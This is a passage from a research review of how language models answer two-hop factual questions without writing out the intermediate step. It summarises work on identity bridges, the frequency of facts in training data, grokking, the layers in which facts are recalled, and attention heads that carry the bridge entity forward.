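Even a perfectly readable bridge might not help the model complete the second look-up. After the first look-up, the hidden state has to contain "Cambodia" in a form that the layers handling the second look-up treat the same way as the word "Cambodia" in the input. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) argue in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* that ordinary single-fact training doesn't guarantee this.

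For the anthem question, a model might learn from one fact that the university is in Cambodia and from another that Cambodia's anthem is "Nokor Reach". Cambodia is an output in the first fact and an input in the second. Learning these facts doesn't require the network to represent Cambodia the same way in both roles.

Lin and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on made-up facts of this kind and tested them on two-hop questions that never appeared in training. They took the hidden state the model formed after reading a head entity and its first relation, and inserted it in place of the bridge in the second fact. The model couldn't find the answer from this state at all, although it had learned both facts.

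The researchers then added a third kind of training example, the identity bridge, which maps each bridge entity to itself (Cambodia → Cambodia). With it, the models began to answer unseen two-hop questions. When they removed or corrupted some of these examples, accuracy fell roughly in line with the share left intact.

To explain the effect, they analysed a much simpler network that ignores word order and adds up a fixed set of scores from each input token:

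scores = (sum of the input tokens' vectors) × W

Here W is a matrix that turns the summed vector into a score for every possible output. To fit the training examples, the university's scores must be high for Cambodia. Cambodia's own scores must be high for both Cambodia, because of the identity example, and "Nokor Reach", because of the anthem fact. Gradient descent tends to find solutions that reuse a few shared patterns. The simplest such solution makes the university's scores resemble Cambodia's, which also raises the university's score for "Nokor Reach". The second relation then raises the scores of anthems relative to those of countries, so the correct anthem scores highest.

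Lin and colleagues prove that this simple network answers the unseen questions when training includes the identity examples and the number of entities is large, and that it fails without the identity examples.

The network gets the answer through a direct association between the university and the anthem, without looking up Cambodia and then its anthem. Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut. Unlike the shortcuts that the SOCRATES filters target, it can form from the two single facts alone, even if no document mentions both the university and the anthem. The two ablated prompts in SOCRATES wouldn't detect it either, since both leave out the head entity.

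The mechanism also has limits. When each head entity had only one first relation, transformers modelled on Llama, Qwen and Gemma answered almost every unseen question. Their accuracy fell steadily as that number rose to nine, which is still far fewer than real people and universities have. Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) recovered much of the lost accuracy. In those models, the state formed from the head and first relation moved closer to the bridge entity's own state, and accuracy on unseen questions rose as the two aligned. This is the best evidence here that the bridge's representation needs the right form as well as enough strength, though it comes from small models trained on invented facts.

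### Do large pretrained models have an identity bridge?

Ordinary text often repeats names, so large models may learn the identity bridge without special examples. Lin and colleagues asked OLMo 2 checkpoints to repeat the bridge entities from TwoHopFact, a question set with 52 composition types, and found consistently high accuracy.

However, a model can repeat a word by copying it from the prompt, so repetition doesn't prove that the model would represent an unwritten bridge the same way. The test would be especially weak for years in a model like Mistral, which could repeat "1954" one digit at a time without treating the year as a unit. TwoHopFact has no year bridges, so this problem didn't affect it.

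The researchers also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the single facts in TwoHopFact. They then gave the models prompts that omit the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which leaves out the author. The probability of the right city rose clearly for two-hop questions that the models had learned to answer correctly, but only slightly for those they still got wrong. They found the same pattern on MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions.

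They conclude that correct two-hop answers are associated with a direct link from the head to the answer. But, as with "the spouse of Imagine", a model might interpret "the novel" as a loose reference to its author. The result would then show two-step recall prompted by an odd sentence. The experiment also used facts that the models had just practised, whereas SOCRATES tests facts from pretraining.

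If the conclusion also holds for pretraining, it suggests another explanation for the country result. A university's representation may lie close to its country's, because so much text links the two, and may carry some of the country's attributes. A musician's representation is much less likely to lie close to that of 1954. Models would then do better with countries because the head entity's representation already leads towards the answer, and the Patchscopes result would be a side effect of the same closeness. Lin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, since they report no comparison between countries and years.

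### Strengthening the bridge directly

These explanations predict different results if a researcher inserts a clear representation of the bridge entity into the model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues corrected some of Vicuna 13B's answers in a similar way, but they didn't compare countries with years.

In a version for SOCRATES, a researcher could take the hidden state at the end of a written "1954" in the single-fact sentence about the Nobel Prize and insert it at "born" in the question about Cayabyab, at the same layer. The researcher would do the same with "Cambodia" in the anthem question. If weak bridges cause the gap, the year score should rise a lot while the country score barely changes. If the year score stays low even with a clear 1954 in place, the problem is in the second look-up.

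Inserting 1953 instead would test whether the model uses the state. The answer should change to Hermann Staudinger, who won the chemistry prize that year, unless the model links Cayabyab directly to Pauling.

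## Does frequency in training explain the difference?

If models represent countries more clearly or in a more usable form than years, something in their training must have caused it. Frequency is the obvious candidate, because models learn facts through repeated exposure. It could matter in three ways, each a separate hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Country example | Year example |
|---|---|---|
| Common bridge: the bridge entity itself appears often | "Cambodia" | "1954" |
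| Common facts: text often states the two single facts | the university is in Cambodia; Cambodia's anthem is "Nokor Reach" | Cayabyab was born in 1954; Pauling won the 1954 prize |
| Common compositions: text often combines facts of these two types | other Cambodian institutions with "Nokor Reach" | other people born in 1954 with Pauling |

Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest that models score high when the bridge entity is a country because pretraining text may combine facts about countries unusually often. In earlier fine-tuning studies, models got better at multi-step questions after training on combined facts. The researchers call their explanation speculative and stress that nobody has tested it for pretraining.

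The hypotheses are hard to separate because a country that appears often in training also appears in many facts and many combinations of facts, but their predictions differ. If the frequency of the bridge entity mattered, questions with France as the bridge would be easier than questions with Cambodia, whatever the relations. If the frequency of the single facts mattered, scores would rise with the number of documents that state them. If the frequency of the combinations mattered, two questions with equally familiar facts could still differ in difficulty.

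### Common bridges and common facts

The frequency of the bridge alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The string "1954" is common in dates, captions and bibliographies, but most of those mentions only date something else. Few sentences are about 1954 in the way that many are about Cambodia, so a year could appear more often than a country and still have fewer facts attached to it.

No published study appears to vary the popularity of the bridge while keeping the relations fixed. A researcher could run an easy version of this test on SOCRATES by ranking its 6,975 year questions according to how often the year and the answer share a document, then comparing the top half with the bottom half. At a success rate of 6%, the standard error for each half would be about 0.4 percentage points, or somewhat more because many questions share a year. The 166 country questions are too few for the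 same test.

The evidence on common facts is indirect. In Greenblatt's tests, keeping only easily recalled facts helped Claude Opus 4 but not Gemini 3 Pro.

SOCRATES sets only a minimum for familiarity. Yang, Kassner and colleagues chose facts that they expected to be well known. They required the head and bridge to appear together in at least one Dolma document, and the same for the bridge and answer. They also discarded questions when every open model failed one of the single facts. Beyond that, a fact stated in five documents counts the same as one stated in 50,000, as long as the model correctly completes the sentence stating it. The less familiar fact may be stored too weakly for the model to use it in a two-hop question.

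### Frequency and linear relations

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect frequency to matter even among facts that a model knows. It concerns relations that a model represents in a particularly simple way. For some relations, one matrix W and one vector b turn the hidden state s of any subject into an approximation of its object's hidden state o:

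o ≈ W·s + b

If "country of location" were such a relation, the same W and b would take every university to its country.

The researchers looked for such linear maps in OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B and GPT-J, and counted how often the subjects and objects of each relation appeared together in the training data. For the OLMo models, they could count within the exact training sequences. The average count for a relation strongly correlated with whether a linear map existed. Once it passed a threshold, a good linear map was very likely even early in pretraining, so exposure to the relation mattered more than the length of training.

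In principle, linear maps make chaining easy, because two of them in a row are equivalent to one:

W₂(W₁·s + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)·s + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

This works only if the first map's output has the form the second map needs as input. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary training on single facts doesn't guarantee this.

The result supports the common facts hypothesis if universities appear with their countries more often than people appear with their birth years. This is plausible, since addresses, news reports and rankings often mention a university's country, while a birth year appears mainly in biographies. But the study measured single relations, not two-hop answers, and a correlation can't show that frequency caused the linear maps.

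### Following one model through pretraining

Yang, Kassner and colleagues could examine the effect of exposure in OLMo 7B because its developers published the training data in training order. They tested 557 saved versions of the model, from step 1,000 to step 557,000. They also indexed every training sequence to find when the head appeared with the bridge, the bridge with the answer, or the head with the answer.

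They kept only questions whose head and answer never appeared in the same sequence during the whole training run. This check involves no estimate, so it is more reliable than the search of public corpora used for other models. They also dropped any question that, at any of the 557 checkpoints, OLMo could guess with part of the prompt removed or answered in an unusable form.

That left 110 questions for which the model got both single facts right at some point. It answered 13 of them (11.8%) latently at some point. In 12 of these, it began to answer the two-hop question only after learning both facts.

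The "at some point" standard is generous because each question had 557 chances. A model with an independent 0.1% chance of a lucky hit at each checkpoint would be right at least once about 43% of the time. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to give the same answer, so the real chance of at least one lucky hit is much lower. The order of events is also evidence against luck, because lucky hits could just as well have come before the model learned the facts.

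In the example that Yang, Kassner and colleagues plot, OLMo learned each single fact after reading its two entities together over many training steps. Enough exposure to the single facts is therefore necessary for composing them but not sufficient, since OLMo never managed the other 97 questions. The model also didn't need to read the particular composition it was asked about. Text about other people and places could still have taught it to combine facts of the same type, so the analysis doesn't rule out the common compositions hypothesis. Thirteen successes are too few to compare countries with years.

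### How many composed facts does a network need?

Training a network from scratch on invented facts gives researchers more control. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) created entities linked by 200 kinds of relation. Each entity is the subject of 20 random facts, each linking it to another random entity. A composed fact, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", joins two such facts.

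The researchers set aside 5% of the single facts. The training data included all the single facts, but its only composed facts were a subset of those built entirely from the other 95%. The researchers then tested the network separately on unseen composed facts whose parts had appeared in other compositions during training, and on composed facts built from the 5%, which the network had seen only individually.

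The main variable was the ratio

φ = (composed facts in training) / (single facts available for composing)

With 2,000 entities and φ = 7.2, the eight-layer network, similar in design to GPT-2, had 38,000 single facts available for composing and about 274,000 composed facts. It fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on the unseen compositions in the first test had not exceeded 9.2% by then. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking.

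The network generalised sooner when the ratio φ was higher. At φ = 18, it reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen compositions before it had finished fitting the training data. When Wang and colleagues changed the amount of data by varying the number of entities, with φ fixed at 9, the network generalised at the same pace relative to how fast it fitted the training data.

Wang and colleagues explain this by the number of facts a network must store. A network that memorises everything must store N single facts and φN composed ones, or N(1 + φ) in total. A network that chains needs at most 2N, one copy of each fact for the first step and another for the second. Chaining therefore requires less storage once φ exceeds 1, and the difference grows with φ. Weight decay pushes the network towards the solution that stores less. As this explanation predicts, stronger weight decay made generalisation faster.

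The ratios represent a large share of the possible compositions. Each entity in this world has about 19 facts that can serve as a second step, so φ can't exceed about 19. The training data contained about 95% of all possible compositions at φ = 18 and about 38% at φ = 7.2. Ordinary text surely states a far smaller share of the possible combinations of birth years and laureates. Large models are also trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so they get little of the repetition that the network with φ = 7.2 needed.

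*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) gives approximate thresholds for the ratio in such networks of 3.6 for slow generalisation and up to 18 for fast generalisation. It calculates the ratio separately for each relation. If pretraining works the same way, the training text could contain enough compositions that end in an anthem but too few that end in a laureate.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning, but only if they have lots of training data* (2025) needn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding about data size, because extra multi-hop questions also raise φ when the entities and facts stay the same.

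The network did much worse on Wang and colleagues' second test. After two million training steps, it still couldn't answer any compositions of facts that it had seen only individually. They argue that nothing in training led the network to store a second copy of a fact that never appeared as the second step of a composition.

Their analysis of the hidden states also bears on how much a clear bridge helps, because the bridge entity was already readable in the middle of the network before the network could generalise. During the extra training, the bridge's influence on the answer grew. Composed examples therefore seem to have taught the network to use a bridge it already represented.

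### One copy of a fact for each hop

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) also tested the idea of two copies, by measuring how much a network can store. They trained networks of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on invented profiles of 1,000 to 250,000 people. Each person had 17 relations to other people, such as mother or boss, and four properties, such as employer. They gave the networks every fact as a single-hop question, and ten two-hop questions for each single-hop one.

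There are three ways to store the answers. With N people and R relations, identifying one person takes log₂ N bits. The table leaves out names and properties.

| What the network stores | Bits | With 1,000 people and 17 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once, reused for both hops | N·R·log₂ N | about 169,000 |
| Each fact twice, once for each hop | 2·N·R·log₂ N | about 339,000 |
| Every two-hop answer separately | N·R²·log₂ N | about 2.9 million |

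Earlier work had found that a fully trained network can store about 2 bits per parameter. Assuming that capacity, the performance of networks of different sizes best fitted their storing each fact twice when they answered without chain of thought, and once when they answered with it. Johnston and colleagues don't consider this conclusive, partly because their networks stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single-hop questions. The probes they trained to find the bridge entity in the hidden states did no better on networks that chained facts than on networks that had memorised answers.

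Their tests on held-out questions agree with the two-copy account. When they removed every two-hop question that used a certain fact as its first step, but kept that fact as a single-hop question, the networks failed all the removed questions. The same happened when the fact was the second step. The networks could answer a new two-hop question only if both facts had appeared in the same positions in other two-hop questions.

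More composed text did not always help. In a dataset with four relations instead of 17, the same ten-to-one mixture meant that learning a two-hop answer improved the training objective 2.5 times as much as learning a single fact. Small networks used up their capacity memorising answers and never learned to chain facts, although chaining would have worked better.

### Invented facts in large models

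Small networks trained on random facts may behave differently from models trained on large amounts of web text. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained four existing models on invented facts: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

The main experiment used 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is an invented city. For 450 chains, the models trained on the single facts and on the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, they trained only on the single facts and were tested on the two-hop question. Thirty paraphrases of each item gave 68,580 training examples.

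All four models learned the individual facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the spouse. Without that step, they performed at chance. In the two models whose answer probabilities Balesni and colleagues could measure, the right city got no higher probability than a city from a randomly chosen test answer.

Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their training data may have done too little to make the models learn to chain. Each bridge appears in two single facts and one composed fact, so the ratio of composed to single facts, which Wang and colleagues call φ, is only 0.5. But a higher ratio might not have been enough. The 243 test chains never appeared in composed form. The same was true of 5% of the facts in the grokking experiment, and that network failed on those facts.

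The models did succeed when related facts shared a document. Balesni and colleagues put "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" into the same training document, and Llama 3 8B then scored above chance on the test questions. When they inserted facts about three other couples between the two facts, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten other couples it fell to chance, though the probabilities were still slightly higher for the right answers. Models without this training also succeeded when the prompt contained the facts.

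The shared-document result fits Yang, Kassner and colleagues' idea that models learn country facts "together or in composition", but it can't directly explain the country scores in SOCRATES. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a shared document teaches the model to link Russ directly to Showing. SOCRATES filters out that subject-object shortcut, so shared documents could help there only if they taught the model to combine facts in a way that carried over to other head entities.

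In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. The experiment used 17 kinds of first fact, with about 20 facts of each kind, and 63 kinds of two-hop question.

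The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. If it succeeded only where it knew the second fact, that is roughly 31% of the questions it could have answered. No document mentioned the invented people together with the answers, so a subject-object shortcut can't explain the correct answers. Accuracy varied substantially with the type of bridge entity and the type of answer, as it does in SOCRATES.

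Facts from pretraining therefore have something that newly taught facts lack, at least as second facts. Wang and colleagues' account could explain this. If only the second step needs an extra copy of its fact, Llama may already have an extra copy of the fact about Scala's creator from pretraining, and it needs none for Nadia's favourite language. This conflicts with Johnston and colleagues' finding that the first fact must also have appeared in a composition. The results may differ because Johnston and colleagues' networks had not been trained on most of the kinds of context in which Llama had encountered Scala.

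Balesni and colleagues have not settled on an explanation, but they suggest that for latent two-hop answering to work, a bridge may have to occur in many facts, both as the subject and as the object, or in other two-hop questions. Johnston and colleagues' results suggest a stricter condition, that a model must in effect learn each fact once for each hop. Either way, making a fact usable in latent chains takes extra storage, and training does little to favor using that storage for facts that rarely appear in combination with others in text.

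### Does text combine country facts more often?

The number of facts about a bridge limits how many compositions text can contain. Suppose h head entities lead to a bridge, which has k attributes. Text can state h + k single facts about it and up to h·k composed ones, so the highest possible ratio is

φ_max = h·k / (h + k)

For the couples in Balesni and colleagues' experiment, h and k are both 1, so the ratio is 0.5. It could reach 5 if both were 10, and 20 if both were 40. A bridge that occurs in many facts can therefore support a much higher ratio than one that occurs in two, which would connect the suggestion about many facts to Wang and colleagues' result.

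This limit is not higher for countries than for years. A country with 50 universities and 20 attributes could reach a ratio of about 14, and a year with 2,000 births and 20 events could reach almost 20. If compositions explain the gap, the training text must state a larger share of the possible compositions for countries than for years.

Frequency in training is a plausible explanation for anthems, because each report that mentions a person or institution alongside the national anthem gives the model practice in using the country as a bridge. Text seldom connects birth years with laureates in this way.

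The available counts can't confirm that training frequency explains the difference. In Yang, Kassner and colleagues' audit of Compositional Celebrities, the celebrity and the answer appear together in at least one Dolma document for 84% of the questions whose bridge entity is a country and 89% of those whose bridge entity is a birth year. By this measure, birth-year questions are not at a disadvantage, but the measure doesn't show how many documents mention both or whether any of them connects the two. For questions about a country's rounded latitude, the figure is 100%, probably because a short number appears in almost any long document.

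OLMo's published data would allow a better count. For each second fact in SOCRATES, a researcher could count the training sequences in which the answer appears with other heads of the same bridge, such as sequences that mention Pauling and another person born in 1954. If OLMo composed a fact more often when that count was high, even among facts that appeared equally often on their own, that would support common compositions rather than common facts as the explanation.

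GPT-6 Astra reliably answered Subramani's question about the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. Hardly anyone writes about such a combination, so the answer can't have depended on frequent text combining those types of fact. Astra may have stored facts about elements in a form that it can use after many kinds of first step, which a larger model has more room to do. Frequent compositions could still explain why the models of 2024 did so much better with countries, without being necessary for every model.

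## Does it matter in which layers each relation is recalled?

Where a network stores a fact may matter as much as how often the fact appeared in its training data. A latent answer gets only one pass through the layers, so the model must recall the first fact early enough for later layers to recall the second. If birth years are recalled in late layers and countries in early ones, questions with a birth year as the bridge entity could fail even when the model has stored both facts and recalls the right year.

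The layer numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and layers 12 to 16 hold both the anthems and the Nobel laureates.

| | Anthem question | Laureate question |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity | Cambodia | 1954 |
| Layer at which the model has worked out the bridge | 8 | 20 |
| Layers that hold the second fact | 12–16 | 12–16 |
| Result | "Nokor Reach" | no answer, or a guess |

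The model retrieves 1954 four layers after the last layer that could have recalled Linus Pauling from it. If the model writes "1954" first, the year is already in the input when the next forward pass reaches layer 12.

On this account, a relation that the model recalls early works well as the first relation and badly as the second, while the opposite is true of a relation that it recalls late. Birth year might therefore work badly in the Cayabyab question but well in "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", where the model needs the year only at the end.

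### How often would the order be right by chance?

Balesni and colleagues set out this argument in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, along with a simple calculation. If every fact sits in one layer and facts are spread evenly over L layers, the first fact comes before the second with probability

(L − 1) / 2L

This is 48% for 32 layers and 49% for 80, so a model limited only by layer order should get about half of its two-hop questions right. Balesni and colleagues treat half as a lower bound, because a network may store some facts more than once. With k copies of each fact, at least one pair of copies is in the right order with probability

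1 − (k!)² / (2k)!

which is 83% for two copies and 95% for three.

The best models of 2024 scored about 6% on year questions and about 83% on country questions. Every kind of question would get the same score if facts were spread evenly across layers, or if the only constraint were a rule that applies to all questions alike, such as a minimum number of layers between the two look-ups. For layer order to explain the gap, the layers in which a fact is recalled must depend on its relation, and birth years must be recalled after laureates about 94% of the time.

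To estimate the required difference, suppose the layer at which each fact is recalled varies around its relation's average with a standard deviation of 4 layers. The distance between two facts then has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 layers. A 6% success rate requires the first fact to come, on average, about 9 layers after the second, and an 83% success rate requires it to come about 5 layers before. If models recalled anthems and laureates at the same depth, they would have to recall birth years about 14 layers later than countries. That is more than 40% of the depth of a 32-layer network, so the difference would be easy to detect.

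The alternative reading of the 6% is that order isn't the main obstacle.

### Where the two facts appear in real models

Biran and colleagues looked for the two steps in six open models. They used Patchscopes to read the bridge entity from the last token of the description ("the performer of Imagine") and the answer from the last token of the whole question. They compared questions each model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable.

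| Model (layers) | Bridge, solved | Bridge, failed | Answer, solved | Answer, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The bridge appears in the lower layers and the answer several layers later, as they must if the layer-order argument is correct. The difference between solved and failed questions is much less clear. The bridge appeared later in failed questions than in solved ones for four models, and slightly earlier for the other two. The largest delay was 3 layers, in LLaMA 3 8B.

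A second measurement fits the argument better. Biran and colleagues also recorded when important information first moved from the description to the last token, mainly by blocking attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time. In LLaMA 3 8B, this happened at layer 10.2 on average in solved questions, after the bridge became readable at layer 8.9. In failed questions it happened at layer 7.5, before the bridge became readable at layer 11.9. LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 70B show the same reversal. In failed questions, the model may have passed the description on before working out whom or what it described. However, the test for these questions was looser because it counted any change in the model's output, which could make the information seem to move earlier.

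Some failures seem to happen after both look-ups. In 33–65% of the questions the model got wrong, Patchscopes could decode the correct answer from the last token at some layer.

### Back-patching

If the second look-up comes too late, giving the model more layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this by back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and lets the model continue from there. In the invented example, copying the state from layer 20 back to layer 8 would make 1954 available before the layers that hold the laureates.

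| Model | Failures repaired at the end of the description | Failures repaired at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

In these figures, a question counts as repaired if any pairing of a later and an earlier layer gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairings and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each pairing had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, 39% of the failures in a 32-layer model would look repaired. Neighbouring pairings behave alike, so luck probably accounts for much less than 39%. Copying in states from unrelated questions would show how many of the repairs are due to luck. Biran and colleagues present back-patching as a way to analyse models rather than run them, because nobody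 knows in advance which pairing will work.

The back-patching repairs show that in many failures the network had the information it needed and could use it when that information passed through some layers again. They don't show that the first fact was recalled too late. In the LLaMA models, back-patching worked better at the last token than at the description, which suggests a problem with the second step.

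Biran and colleagues balanced their samples across types of bridge entity but pooled the results, so the repair rates can't be compared by bridge type or by relation.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026) casts doubt on the strict sequence itself. It reports that for Llama 3, the final answer became readable no later than the first bridge entity in a substantial share of questions. This share grew with the number of hops. Such cases should be rare if the model had to complete each step before starting the next. The model may have reached the answer by another route, such as a direct association with the head entity. Or it may have used the bridge before the researchers' method could detect it, since a hidden state can influence later layers without being easy to read.

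### Training facts into the right layers

Balesni and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3 8B could compose facts placed in the right order across its layers, using the invented couples and birthplaces described earlier. They trained only layers 0–12 on the first facts ("Russ is married to Hay"), then only layers 12–24 on the second facts ("Hay was born in Showing"), and finally all layers on two-hop questions. They went through the three stages twice so that the model wouldn't forget the earlier material.

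The model still answered the test questions at chance level. The probability it gave the right answers rose slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also weakened its ability to recall single facts and to answer with chain of thought, though neither fell to zero. If layer order had been the only obstacle, the model should have answered a fair number of the questions correctly.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to make the model work out the bridge early. During training they added a penalty whenever the hidden state at the end of the description, after layer 10 of 32, failed to encode the spouse. In one version the state had to predict the spouse's name through the logit lens, and in the other it had to resemble the vector for that name. The penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on new ones, so the model had learned the spouses in the training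 questions without learning to find others. Accuracy on new questions didn't improve.

Both experiments used facts that the model had only just learned, which models combine badly anyway. They show that the right order isn't enough, but they don't rule out that the wrong order does harm. The layer-selective design also gives the layers different inputs in training and testing. When layers 12–24 learn that Hay was born in Showing, the word "Hay" is in the prompt. In the two-hop question, those layers receive a hidden state that lower layers formed from "Russ's spouse". Balesni and colleagues suspect that this mismatch, which Lin and colleagues also studied, causes the failure.

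### Why the upper layers may lack the second fact

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what upper layers learn from single facts. They trained an eight-layer network on invented facts built the same way as in Wang, Yue and colleagues' grokking experiments, where 5% of the single facts never appear in a composed fact during training. They tested every combination of facts that had and hadn't appeared in compositions.

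| First fact appeared in compositions | Second fact appeared in compositions | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | about 100% | 100% |
| no | yes | over 80% | 97% |
| yes | no | about 0% | 97% |
| no | no | about 0% | 84% |

The standard network could combine two facts only if the second had appeared in compositions during training. It also learned to handle first facts that had not, but only late in its 3.5 million training steps. This result agrees with Balesni and colleagues' experiment on favourite programming languages but not with Johnston and colleagues' results, where both facts had to appear in training compositions. Longer training might explain the difference, but the datasets also differ.

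Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the model moves from the first step to the second. By layer 5, the bridge entity was strongly present at the position of the first relation. From layer 6, the answer began to emerge at the position of the second relation.

They then checked whether the network represents a bridge the same way regardless of which fact leads to it. In terms of the earlier example, they took a question that goes through Cambodia and replaced the layer-5 state for Cambodia with one from a different fact, such as the birthplace of a Cambodian musician. If the two states are interchangeable, the network should still name the anthem. Early in training it usually didn't. Swapping in states from practised facts began to work at about the time the network learned to answer new questions made of practised facts. Swapping in states from unpractised facts began to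 work later, when the network learned to answer questions whose first fact was unpractised. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the network was using that state.

#### Mapping instead of looking up

This explains why an unpractised first fact can work, but not why an unpractised second fact fails. To explain the failure, Zhang and colleagues compared what the upper layers have to do in each case.

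When the network learns the single fact that Cambodia's anthem is "Nokor Reach", its lower layers look up the anthem. By layer 5, the hidden state at the relation's position already encodes the anthem, and the upper layers only turn it into an output word, which the researchers call mapping. In the two-hop question, the lower layers find Cambodia, so the upper layers have to look up the anthem from a hidden state. The researchers call this reasoning, and learning single facts doesn't train the upper layers to do it.

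Two tests support the distinction. First, Zhang and colleagues fitted a single matrix to predict the final layer's state from the layer-5 state. Its predictions were almost perfect for single facts but much worse for two-hop questions, as expected if the upper layers do little more than convert the answer for single facts but have to look it up for two-hop questions. Second, they blocked attention in three layers at a time. Blocking layers 6–8 from attending to the subject barely affected recall of single facts, but blocking the same layers from attending to the bridge's position reduced two-hop accuracy to almost zero.

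The 50% calculation assumes that facts are spread evenly over the layers, but in this network, training on single facts put the look-ups in the lower half. Without training on compositions, the upper layers did not learn a second copy of the facts, so the second look-up nearly always came too late. A score near zero is therefore expected even if the first fact is not recalled unusually late.

#### Repair by looped layers

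If only the lower layers store the fact, one remedy is to use them twice. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so the hidden states from the first pass go through those layers again. The looped network answered most questions of all four kinds, as the table above shows.

Looping also changed how the network represents the bridge entity. In the looped network, the layer-5 state that encodes an unwritten bridge had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the layer-1 state of the same entity when written, compared with about 0 in the standard network (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated). The looped network has to put both states in a common form because the same layers process them.

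The repair also worked, though less fully, in a network built like Llama and on sentences made from Wikidata facts. On the Wikidata sentences, looped networks answered 74–79% of the questions in which only the second fact was unpractised, and 62–66% of those in which neither fact was practised. Loops also need enough layers, since a four-layer version answered only about 10% of the questions in which neither fact was practised.

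Training layers 6–8 directly on the missing facts, presented as hidden states instead of words, also helped considerably. This is good evidence that the upper layers' problem was a lack of practice with those facts. However, all the main results come from small networks, and random facts don't have distinct entity types such as country and year.

Subramani's untested hypothesis about GPT-6 Astra describes the same remedy.

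### The heads that carry the bridge forward

Between the two look-ups, attention has to move the bridge from the description to the end of the question. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, searched for the attention heads that do this in two 80-layer models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which have 5,120 heads each. They scored each head by adding how much it mattered to the two-hop question and to the first fact alone, then subtracting how much it mattered to the second fact alone. This score favours heads that matter when the model has to infer the bridge and not when the prompt names it.

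They asked the questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Further filtering left 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen that mattered in all five languages. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages typically lowered the probability of the right answer by a factor of 2 to 8, depending on the model and language. The effect on the log probability was 39 to 89 times that of replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

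The researchers also found heads specific to each language other than English, between 8 and 31 per language in Llama and between 28 and 87 in Qwen. The general and language-specific heads cluster in layers 14–38 in Llama and peak in layers 47–57 in Qwen, where the Korean-specific heads dominate. This suggests that each model must recall the first fact before roughly the end of its range. If the bridge entity were resolved only at layer 45, it would be too late for nearly all of the heads that could carry it in Llama, but not in Qwen. However, Qwen has only about 23 layers left for the second look-up after layer 57, while Llama has about 42 after layer 38. If two-hop questions fail because the first relation is recalled too late, two models of the same depth could fail on different questions.

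Kim and colleagues also doubled the output of the general heads on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. This corrected 37–52% of the answers in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, compared with averages of about 10% and 5% for random heads. Since the model had already combined the same facts in English, it must have had them in usable layers and sent the bridge forward too weakly or in the wrong form. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions that a model fails in every language, as it probably does with most year questions. Doubling the heads specific to one language, on all the questions the model got wrong in that language, corrected only 5–17%. Doubling the general heads also made 10–13% of the previously correct answers wrong.

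The dataset has 29 relations and 17 categories of entity, but Kim and colleagues report no results by relation or by bridge type. Countries are the bridge in 18,893 of the 82,020 questions, and none of the categories is a year. The data could be used to compare countries with people or companies as bridges. It could also be used to compare second relations that follow the same country, since 2,161 questions end in an anthem and 4,141 end in a currency.

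### What is known about countries and years

I found no published studies comparing the layers in which models recall country relations and year relations. The closest studies examine how recall of a single fact unfolds.

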